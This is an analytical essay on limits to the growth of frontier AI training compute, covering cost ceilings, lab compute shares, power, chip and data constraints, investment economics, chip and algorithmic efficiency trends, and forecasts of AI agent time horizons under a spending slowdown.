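Company budgets put a rough upper limit on the cost of a training run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* finds that AI's power use divides about equally between training, experiments and inference. If OpenAI's spending divides the same way, it has about $17 billion a year for training, and a run that used all of that money for six months would cost about $8 billion.

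The first row of the table is the central case, with spending of $2 billion at the end of 2026, growth of 2.7× a year and a ceiling of 1% of US output. Each of the other rows changes one input. The number of doublings assumes the ceiling stays at 1% of current US output, while the number of years allows for output growing 5% a year.

| Change to the central case | Doublings left | Years left | Year of reaching the ceiling |
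|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 5.4 | 2032 |
| Starting cost of $1 billion | 8.3 | 6.1 | 2033 |
| Starting cost of $8 billion | 5.3 | 3.9 | 2030 |
| Cost grows 3.5× a year | 7.3 | 4.2 | 2031 |
| Cost grows 2.4× a year | 7.3 | 6.2 | 2033 |
| Cost grows 1.7× a year, like capex | 7.3 | 10.6 | 2037 |
| Ceiling of 0.1% of US output | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2029 |
| Ceiling of 0.4%, as for the Manhattan Project | 6.0 | 4.4 | 2031 |
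| Ceiling of 10% of US output | 10.7 | 7.8 | 2034 |
| Ceiling of 1% of world output | 9.3 | 6.8 | 2033 |

The growth rate again matters more than the ceiling or the starting cost. A tenfold error in the ceiling moves the date by about two and a half years in the central case, and by less than two years if costs grow 3.5× a year. An eightfold difference in the starting cost moves it by a little over two years. If the cost of the largest run grew only as fast as the hyperscalers' capex, the ceiling would be more than a decade away.

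### Why the two counts differ

Total AI investment could reach 5% of US output within two years, while the cost of a single training run would take more than five years to reach 1%. This is partly because investment includes the full price of equipment, while the cost of a run includes only the share of that price used up during the run. If chips last four years, a nine-month run uses up about a fifth of their price, so a run costing 1% of US output would need equipment worth about 5% of output.

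Computing equipment is only about two thirds of an AI campus's cost, so the whole industry would have to invest at the 2026 level for three years to buy enough for that one run, with none left for anyone else to use. The 1% ceiling for a single run is therefore plausible only if total investment first rises well above its present share.

The rest of the gap exists because the largest run uses a very small share of the world's AI computing power, so it can grow for some time by taking a larger share. If the 5× trend held, the largest run of late 2026 used about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, which would occupy roughly 670,000 H100 chips for six months at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI estimates that computing power equal to 16 million H100s was operating at the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier. If it tripled again, the total is now near 50 million, and the largest run used a little over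 1% of it. Raising that share to 20% would allow the largest run to grow about fifteenfold, or nearly four doublings, without anyone buying more chips.

The leading laboratories could also expand by taking over computing that others now use. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30%. With the laboratories inside Google and Meta included, the total was probably still under half. Much of the remainder ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and models that anyone can download. Some of this computing has already moved to the leaders. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its first Colossus data centre and part of the second for up to $15 billion a year.

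In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. The world's total will probably grow more slowly than 3× a year, because sales of new computing power are growing only 2.5× a year. If the total also grew 2.5× a year, the two companies would need all of it in about three and a half years.

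They would run into constraints long before that. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* summarises research from May 2026 which found that demand for the output of AI models was growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. By then, the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% that year. A laboratory that moves chips from serving customers to training loses revenue, and it loses more per chip when capacity is short. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading laboratories are using most of the available compute, they could keep growing fourfold a year only if total capex more than doubled every year. The limit on all AI investment would then apply to training runs too.

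### Power, chips, data and latency

Physical limits could stop training runs from growing before a lack of money does. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, estimated how large a run each of four limits would allow by 2030. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training used, would probably be possible.

| Limit | Supply assumed by 2030 | Largest run, in operations |
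|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for training | 20 million to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Present networks, larger batches | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The power estimate starts from the training run of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, which took 4 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,000 H100s and needed 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient by 2030, shorter number formats to halve the power needed, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

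To see whether one developer could get that much power, Epoch AI projected that American data centres would grow from 40 gigawatts of capacity to 90 by 2030, with about 30 of the 90 for AI. The largest company might hold a third of that AI capacity and use 80% of its share, or 8 gigawatts, for a single training run. It would probably have to spread the run over several sites, but Epoch AI judged the delay and data traffic between sites manageable.

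Chip supply depends on factories that package processors together with fast memory. Epoch AI expected chip production to grow 30% to 100% a year. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations needs the equivalent of almost 20 million H100 chips, so if one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, the total would have to be about 100 million. Data was less of a worry because the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 30 times as many as the largest known training sets. Images and video might triple the usable total.

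Latency is the time that chips spend waiting for each other's results. A model processes each batch of training data through its layers in order, so a larger model takes longer per batch however many chips it uses. Larger batches help, but beyond a certain size each additional example improves the model very little. Epoch AI expected power to limit training first, then chips, and latency last.

The supply of chips has since grown faster than Epoch AI expected. If about 50 million H100 equivalents are operating now and the total grows 2.5× a year, the world will have 100 million by autumn 2027. Power has grown roughly as forecast, and the American total is now about 57 gigawatts, close to the 53 gigawatts implied by Epoch AI's central growth rate of 15% a year. The 183 gigawatts that Van Nieuwerburgh expects by 2032 would require growth of 21% a year, still within Epoch AI's range of 10% to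 30%.

Building power stations is affordable by the standards of AI spending. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030, supplying power would cost about 40% as much as the chips. The difficulty is speed, because developers can build gas or solar plants in under two years, but transmission lines typically take about ten.

Epoch AI's estimate implies an earlier limit than the cost table does. Starting from Grok 4 and growing 4× to 5× a year, the largest training run reaches 2 × 10²⁹ operations during 2029. At the present rate of improvement in price-performance, a run of that size would cost around $40 billion, or 0.1% of US output, which is more than three doublings below the 1% ceiling. If power supply turns out to be at the top of Epoch AI's range, the largest run could be ten times bigger. Growth would then reach the limit about a year and a half later, still before the central case reaches its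 ceiling in 2032.

A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again concluded that every major trend could continue to 2030. It listed a change in investor sentiment, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of an earlier slowdown. Total spending depends on investors more than individual training runs do, because the hyperscalers already spend more than their operations bring in.

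### Whether AI income could raise the ceiling

If AI made the economy grow much faster than the 5% a year assumed so far, the dollar ceiling on AI spending would rise too, and investors might accept spending a larger share of the economy on AI.

Wachter and Wachter tried to infer how much income companies expect from how much they invest. Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. AI companies want capital in proportion to their productivity, so a sudden rise in productivity makes them invest heavily to catch up. Before the boom, the five hyperscalers invested $155 billion a year. If equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, that was enough to maintain a stock worth $620 billion. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the companies will invest $2,452 billion between 2024 and 2027. For that to be worthwhile, productivity in the AI sector must have risen by a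 factor of

(2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.7

The 0.75 is the part of the original stock that survives the first year. The 1.75 covers the enlarged stock and three years of replacements for what wears out.

Wachter and Wachter then allow for two more rises of the same size, in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50% chance. The table shows the economy after 2030 in each case. The last column follows from their assumptions, under which AI companies spend about 22% of their output on replacing equipment.

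| Further rises | Probability | AI's share of output | Increase in GDP from AI | AI investment per year | Investment, share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5% | $441 billion | 1.7% |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1,186 billion | 4.1% |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3,192 billion | 8.4% |

Investment in 2026 is already above the level that is sustainable in the model without another rise in productivity. If productivity doesn't rise again, investment would fall to about half its present level. With one more rise, it could settle less than one doubling above its present share of output, and with two, less than two doublings above. Companies might spend more than that for a few years while they catch up, but even the most extreme case doesn't support a long run of further doublings. Economic growth alone would add little, because if the ceiling is a fixed share of output,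 58% more output allows only two thirds of a doubling in spending.

The model also cannot show that the income will arrive, because it assumes that the companies are investing wisely and works out what must be true for that to be so. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the investment may be a bubble, and that companies in a winner-take-all race can each invest as if they will win and together build too much. Their paper has not been peer reviewed. Its lowest estimate of AI's effect on GDP is several times higher than that of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects about 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity over ten years.

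In *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Martens (2024) extrapolated the growth in training costs to $60 billion for one model in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035. He assumed that infrastructure costs roughly ten times as much as a training run and that five companies each build their own. Total investment would then be $2.5 trillion in 2030 and $250 trillion, or 160% of world output, in 2035.

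The 2035 figure shows that the trend must slow before then. The 2030 figure looks less alarming than Martens suggested. By his own numbers, it is 1.7% of world GDP; the 7% he gave as its share of GDP is its share of world investment. The hyperscalers would also reach the 2030 figure if their capex matched Bank of America's estimate for 2027 and then grew 29% a year, much more slowly than it is growing now.

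Martens also calculated how large an economy would be needed to repay $1 trillion of AI investment. If AI raised productivity by 3% in the nine tenths of the economy outside the digital sector, total output would rise 2.7%. If AI companies kept half of that gain, they would need an economy of about $74 trillion to recover the investment, roughly the size of all the advanced economies combined. He concluded that $1 trillion is a plausible choke point for AI investment.

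This test is too strict for a single investment, because it requires the investment to pay for itself within a year, while the equipment lasts several years and the productivity gain may last longer. But companies are now close to spending $1 trillion every year. Under Wachter and Wachter's assumptions, companies that kept this up would own $4 trillion of equipment. They would need $1 trillion a year to replace what wears out and $600 billion a year for the 15% return investors require. If they kept half the gains, earning this $1.6 trillion would require productivity outside the digital sector across the advanced economies to be about 4.7% higher permanently. That is about three years of growth at the 1.5% a year that Martens takes as normal.

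An economy could plausibly gain that much from AI, but the income is still far short of $1.6 trillion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $100 billion, and other companies' AI sales don't add nearly enough to make up the difference. Anthropic's annual revenue rate grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. If income kept growing at anything like that pace, it could support one or two more doublings of investment. Each further doubling would also double the income investors need.

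## What growth would remain if spending stopped rising

Once spending stops rising, training compute can grow only as fast as the amount of compute a dollar buys. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculated that if compute kept growing about 5× a year until 2030, the largest training runs would use roughly 3,000 times as much as they do today. If AI chips kept getting cheaper as fast as they have been, a fixed budget would buy only about six times as much compute after five years.

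### Nesov's projection

*Slowdown After 2028* applies this reasoning to the largest training systems. Nesov compared the roughly 24,000 Nvidia chips OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 newer Blackwell chips planned for a site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. The Abilene system performs about 160 times as many operations a second, an increase of 3.55× a year. The cost of the largest systems was rising 2.35× a year, from $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 to about $25 billion in 2026. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thought borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become much more capable by then.

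He therefore assumed that spending would level off after 2028, leaving growth of 1.4× a year from better price-performance. The largest system's computing power would rise about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. Another 2,000-fold rise at 1.4× a year would take 22 years, until 2050.

Epoch AI's newer estimate of price-performance growth, 1.49× a year, shortens the 22 years to 19, with a range of 15 to 25 based on its 90% interval. That rate may be closer to Nesov's than it looks, because performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, or 1.4× a year. Epoch AI also counts only the price of the chips, while Nesov included buildings, power and networking.

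It is less clear whether the largest systems will grow as fast as Nesov projected until 2028. Colossus 2 already has more computing power than Nesov expected at Abilene, which was the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, but Nesov's projection implies about 7 million by then. A developer could make up the difference by training across several sites.

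A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected a milder slowdown. The commenter estimated that computing per unit of chip area was improving 1.35× a year, production of AI chips was growing 1.65× and the share of chips in the largest run was growing 1.5×, for a combined growth of about 3.3× a year. If spending levelled off, the share would stop growing and production growth would slow to about 1.3× a year. AI chips then used only 5% to 10% of TSMC's most advanced capacity, but growth would need new factories once the spare capacity ran out. With hardware improving 1.2× a year, compute would grow 1.56× a year, and another 2,000-fold rise would take 17 years.

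Growth of 1.3× a year for 17 years would mean making almost 90 times as much silicon. Spending could stay flat only if silicon became that much cheaper, and Nesov replied that the cost of silicon probably wouldn't fall because wafers are getting more complicated to make. The commenter's 1.56× is therefore more plausible if spending keeps rising slowly than if it stays flat.

Another 2,000-fold rise might also improve models less than the first. Nesov calculated that a model trained on the $140 billion system would ideally need about 1,400 trillion tokens of text if it had a sparse design, in which only a small part of the model processes each token. With 100 trillion usable tokens, the developer would have to train on the same text 14 times. Nesov also doubted that reasoning training, which rewards models for answers that a computer can check, would make them much more capable. That doubt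 looks weaker now, because Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

### Flat, growing with the economy, or falling

The way spending stops rising makes the most difference in the first few years. The table assumes that price-performance improves 1.45× a year, Epoch AI's rate before adjusting for inflation, and that the economy grows 5% a year. In the last three rows, spending falls as it did in an earlier slump and then grows with the economy.

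| Spending after its peak | Computing bought per year, four years after the peak | Years until a 2,000-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Flat in dollars | 4.4× the peak year | 20 |
| Constant share of GDP | 5.4× | 18 |
| Halves in three years, like telecommunications after 2000 | 2.3× | 20 |
| Falls by three quarters in four years, like railroads after 1871 | 1.1× | 22 |
| Falls by 89% in four years, like railroads after 1893 | 0.5× | 24 |

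On Nesov's path before 2028, computing power rises 160-fold in four years. Even the mildest slowdown in the table gives about a thirtieth of that.

A slump makes less difference over two decades, because price-performance and economic growth together make up for each halving of spending in less than two years. But it could stop growth in the short run. Four years into a collapse like the one in the 1890s, developers would be buying half as much new computing as at the peak.

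Total computing in use would keep growing faster than purchases for a few years, because chips bought before spending levelled off would still be running. If chips last four years, and purchases of computing had been growing 2.5× a year before dollar spending went flat, the total would grow 1.85× in the first year, 1.65× in the second and 1.5× in the third. It would then settle at 1.45×, the yearly growth in computing per dollar. The largest training run could also keep growing for a while by taking a larger share of the total.

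### Whether chips would keep improving

These calculations assume that chips keep improving at the same rate when sales stop growing. AI chips haven't yet had a long period of flat sales, so nobody has been able to test this.

If Wright's law explained all the improvement in AI chips, their learning rate would be about 25%, since the computing power sold has grown 2.5× a year while price-performance has improved 1.45×. If spending then grew only as fast as the economy, price-performance would eventually improve by about 3% a year and the computing power bought would grow 9% a year. Another 2,000-fold rise in computing power would take more than ninety years. If production experience explains only half the improvement, as Lafond and colleagues found for wartime production, computing power would grow about 1.34× a year and the same rise would take 26 years. Our World in Data's *Learning curves*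 notes that prices went back to falling more slowly when demand for weapons shrank after the war, which fits a partial slowdown.

The longer record of AI chips suggests that volume is not the main cause. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues fitted trends to 102 data-centre chips that Nvidia released from 2007 to 2025 (*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). Performance per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic rose 41% a year, close to the 45% that Epoch AI measured from 2023 to 2025. If volume were the main cause, progress should have sped up much more when sales took off in 2023.

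Some of that 41% came from changes that Nvidia can't repeat. It added circuits for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and cores specialised for AI calculations in 2017, and together these raised 16-bit performance about tenfold. In 32-bit arithmetic, performance per dollar rose only 31% a year. Nvidia's newest chips support numbers as short as 4 bits, and Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that shortening numbers can keep producing gains.

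Memory improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Each dollar bought about 9% more memory capacity a year and 8% more bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between memory and processor. For work limited by memory, what a fixed budget buys might therefore grow by far less than 1.45× a year. The newest chips have done better, judging by the growth of agentic inference capacity in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

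Chip sales also pay for research, so research budgets might stop growing too. The history of Moore's law suggests that improvement would then slow gradually rather than stop. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that research effort had to grow about 7% a year to keep chip density rising steadily. If the same is true of AI chips, and each advance makes the next one harder, then holding research effort constant would divide the logarithm of the yearly improvement factor by 1 + 0.07*t* after *t* years. After ten years, price-performance would still be improving 1.24× a year. The decline would be faster if recent progress has depended on research budgets growing much more than 7% a year, which is likely during a boom.

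Physical limits leave some room for improvement. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that a dollar spent on hardware now buys about 10¹⁸ operations a year and could eventually buy 10²³. At 1.45× a year, that 100,000-fold improvement would take 31 years. But the upper figure depends on electricity at about one cent per kilowatt-hour, chips that last ten years, and an energy efficiency about 17 times higher than the model's own figure for 16-bit arithmetic. With the 16-bit figure, the possible improvement is roughly 6,000-fold, enough for one more 2,000-fold rise but not two.

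### Savings that happen only once

One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* estimated that data centres using Nvidia chips would cost 30% to 60% less if Nvidia lost most of its profit margin. Nesov took 60% as the maximum saving and calculated that it would cut 2.8 years from his 22. At 1.45× a year, a saving of 30% to 60% equals one to two and a half years of progress.

Specialised chips offer a saving of similar size. Google's TPU v6e provides about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025, so if every buyer could switch, the gain would also be worth about two and a half years. But much of this gain counts the same saving twice, because Epoch AI's price for the TPU doesn't include a margin like Nvidia's. Further specialisation could bring more, though Del Sozzo and colleagues describe it as a way to keep improving performance "at least temporarily".

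Second-hand chips would probably help less than second-hand fibre did after 2001. Nvidia's GB300 has 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100 bought at the 2025 price of $26,000. A used H100 would therefore have to sell for less than about $11,000 to provide cheaper computing, and its higher electricity use per operation and shorter remaining life lower that threshold further. Bankruptcies could push prices well below that, but the benefit would fade as the chips wore out.

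### Algorithmic efficiency

Developers also find ways to get the same results from less compute, and this trend may be faster than the improvement in chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 estimate of efficiency gains of 2× to 6× a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' capabilities from benchmark results, then used their training compute and release dates to work out how much less compute a given capability needed each year. The central estimate was 6× a year. For models at the frontier of algorithmic efficiency it was 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×.

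Trained models are also getting cheaper to use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. This decline reflects better hardware and economic forces such as competition, as well as better algorithms.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical post from February 2026, estimates that better core training methods have probably produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. Its author, who admits to having no experience training language models, thinks much of the rest came from better data and from engineering that makes fuller use of chips. Gains from such engineering are limited because a chip can't run at more than full speed.

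The post tests this account on nanochat, a model that matches the performance of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 and cost $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2. The author roughly guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better data 8, better training methods 5 and engineering 2.5. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9× a year. One small model is weak evidence about the largest ones, but 1.9× is well below most of the estimates above.

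Part of the measured progress in efficiency may depend on compute growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both save more compute in larger models. Suppose a transformer needs a tenth as much compute as the older design at a small scale and a hundredth at a large scale. A developer who switches once and then scales up will appear to make a further tenfold gain in efficiency without inventing anything new. These gains would end when compute stopped growing.

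Researchers also need compute to test new ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that additional research labour could easily replace compute in its baseline model, but hardly at all in an alternative that accounts for experiments growing along with the leading AI models. The data on research compute and wages were limited, so these estimates don't settle the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists human labour and the compute needed to run AI agents as possible bottlenecks to algorithmic progress.

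Even if algorithmic progress depends on compute, slower growth in compute would take time to affect it. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed, with low confidence, that the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve if compute and hiring stopped growing. The commenter expected that if growth in compute slowed greatly by 2029, progress would be obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032.

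### A forecast for AI agents

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower growth in compute would affect what AI agents can do. It uses the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR, which is the length of task an agent can complete with a given reliability, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. At 50% reliability, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

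The model assumes that the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. It also assumes that experimental compute determines how fast algorithms improve. With growth rates in logarithms, algorithmic progress eventually settles at

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ / β) × growth of experimental compute

where λ measures how much additional experiments help and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If training and experiments each take a constant share of compute, the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of compute, so halving one halves the other. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. When compute growth halves and hiring continues, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

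Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share roughly the same methods. On logarithmic axes, the time horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line, and ten times the compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long. The line flattened somewhat at the upper end, and the researchers did not consider two families decisive evidence.

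The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projection, reported in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, agents that can complete one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the one-month milestone would come seven years later than the earlier trend implies. Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them must come after the slowdown. If the levelling off is real, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

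Both sets of dates now look late. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while Epoch AI's estimates of training compute up to 2025 show no matching acceleration. This is evidence against a fixed relation between the growth rates of time horizons and training compute. The forecast also leaves out the possibility that AI systems could speed up research without additional compute, and assumes that hardware will keep improving at its past rate.

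The same framework implies that algorithms have improved about 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2× to 37×. Suppose compute growth falls from 4× a year to 1.45×. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, it falls to 1.4× a year, and effective compute grows 2× a year instead of 14×. If algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute, effective compute still grows 5× a year. After ten years, the faster rate gives almost ten thousand times as much effective compute as the slower one, a far larger difference than any of the savings on chips could make.

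### What a profit-maximising developer would spend

*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* models a developer with no competitors. Each customer starts paying when the LLM's quality passes their own threshold, and quality improves only if the LLM's size and its training data grow together. Better chips make a larger LLM worth training, and better algorithms can too, so the most profitable budget can grow as chips and algorithms improve.

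How fast spending can grow profitably depends on how customers value quality. If chips stop improving and algorithms keep improving 3× a year, spending can grow profitably by at most 3× a year when willingness to pay rises with the logarithm of quality, and by at most 4.66× when it rises in direct proportion to quality, the most generous case in the model. The observed growth rate of 5× a year exceeds both limits, and the paper concludes that developers are spending more than would be profitable if chips stopped improving.

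But the 5× is growth in operations, while the limits apply to dollars. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year, which is between the two limits, and the 2.4× estimate of cost growth is below both. The paper makes the same comparison when it assumes that chips keep improving, where the lower limit is 4.1×, so it doesn't show that present spending is growing too fast in that case either. If chips stopped improving, though, keeping compute growth at 5× a year would require spending to grow just as fast, which is above both limits.

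The limits also assume that algorithms keep improving 3× a year. If that rate slowed to 1.4×, as in the example above, the limits would fall to 1.4× and 1.6× a year. Slower growth in compute could therefore reduce the growth in spending that developers find profitable, and so slow compute growth further. If developers ran out of training data before they ran out of money, the most profitable budget in the model would shrink as chips improved, because processing the same data would cost less.
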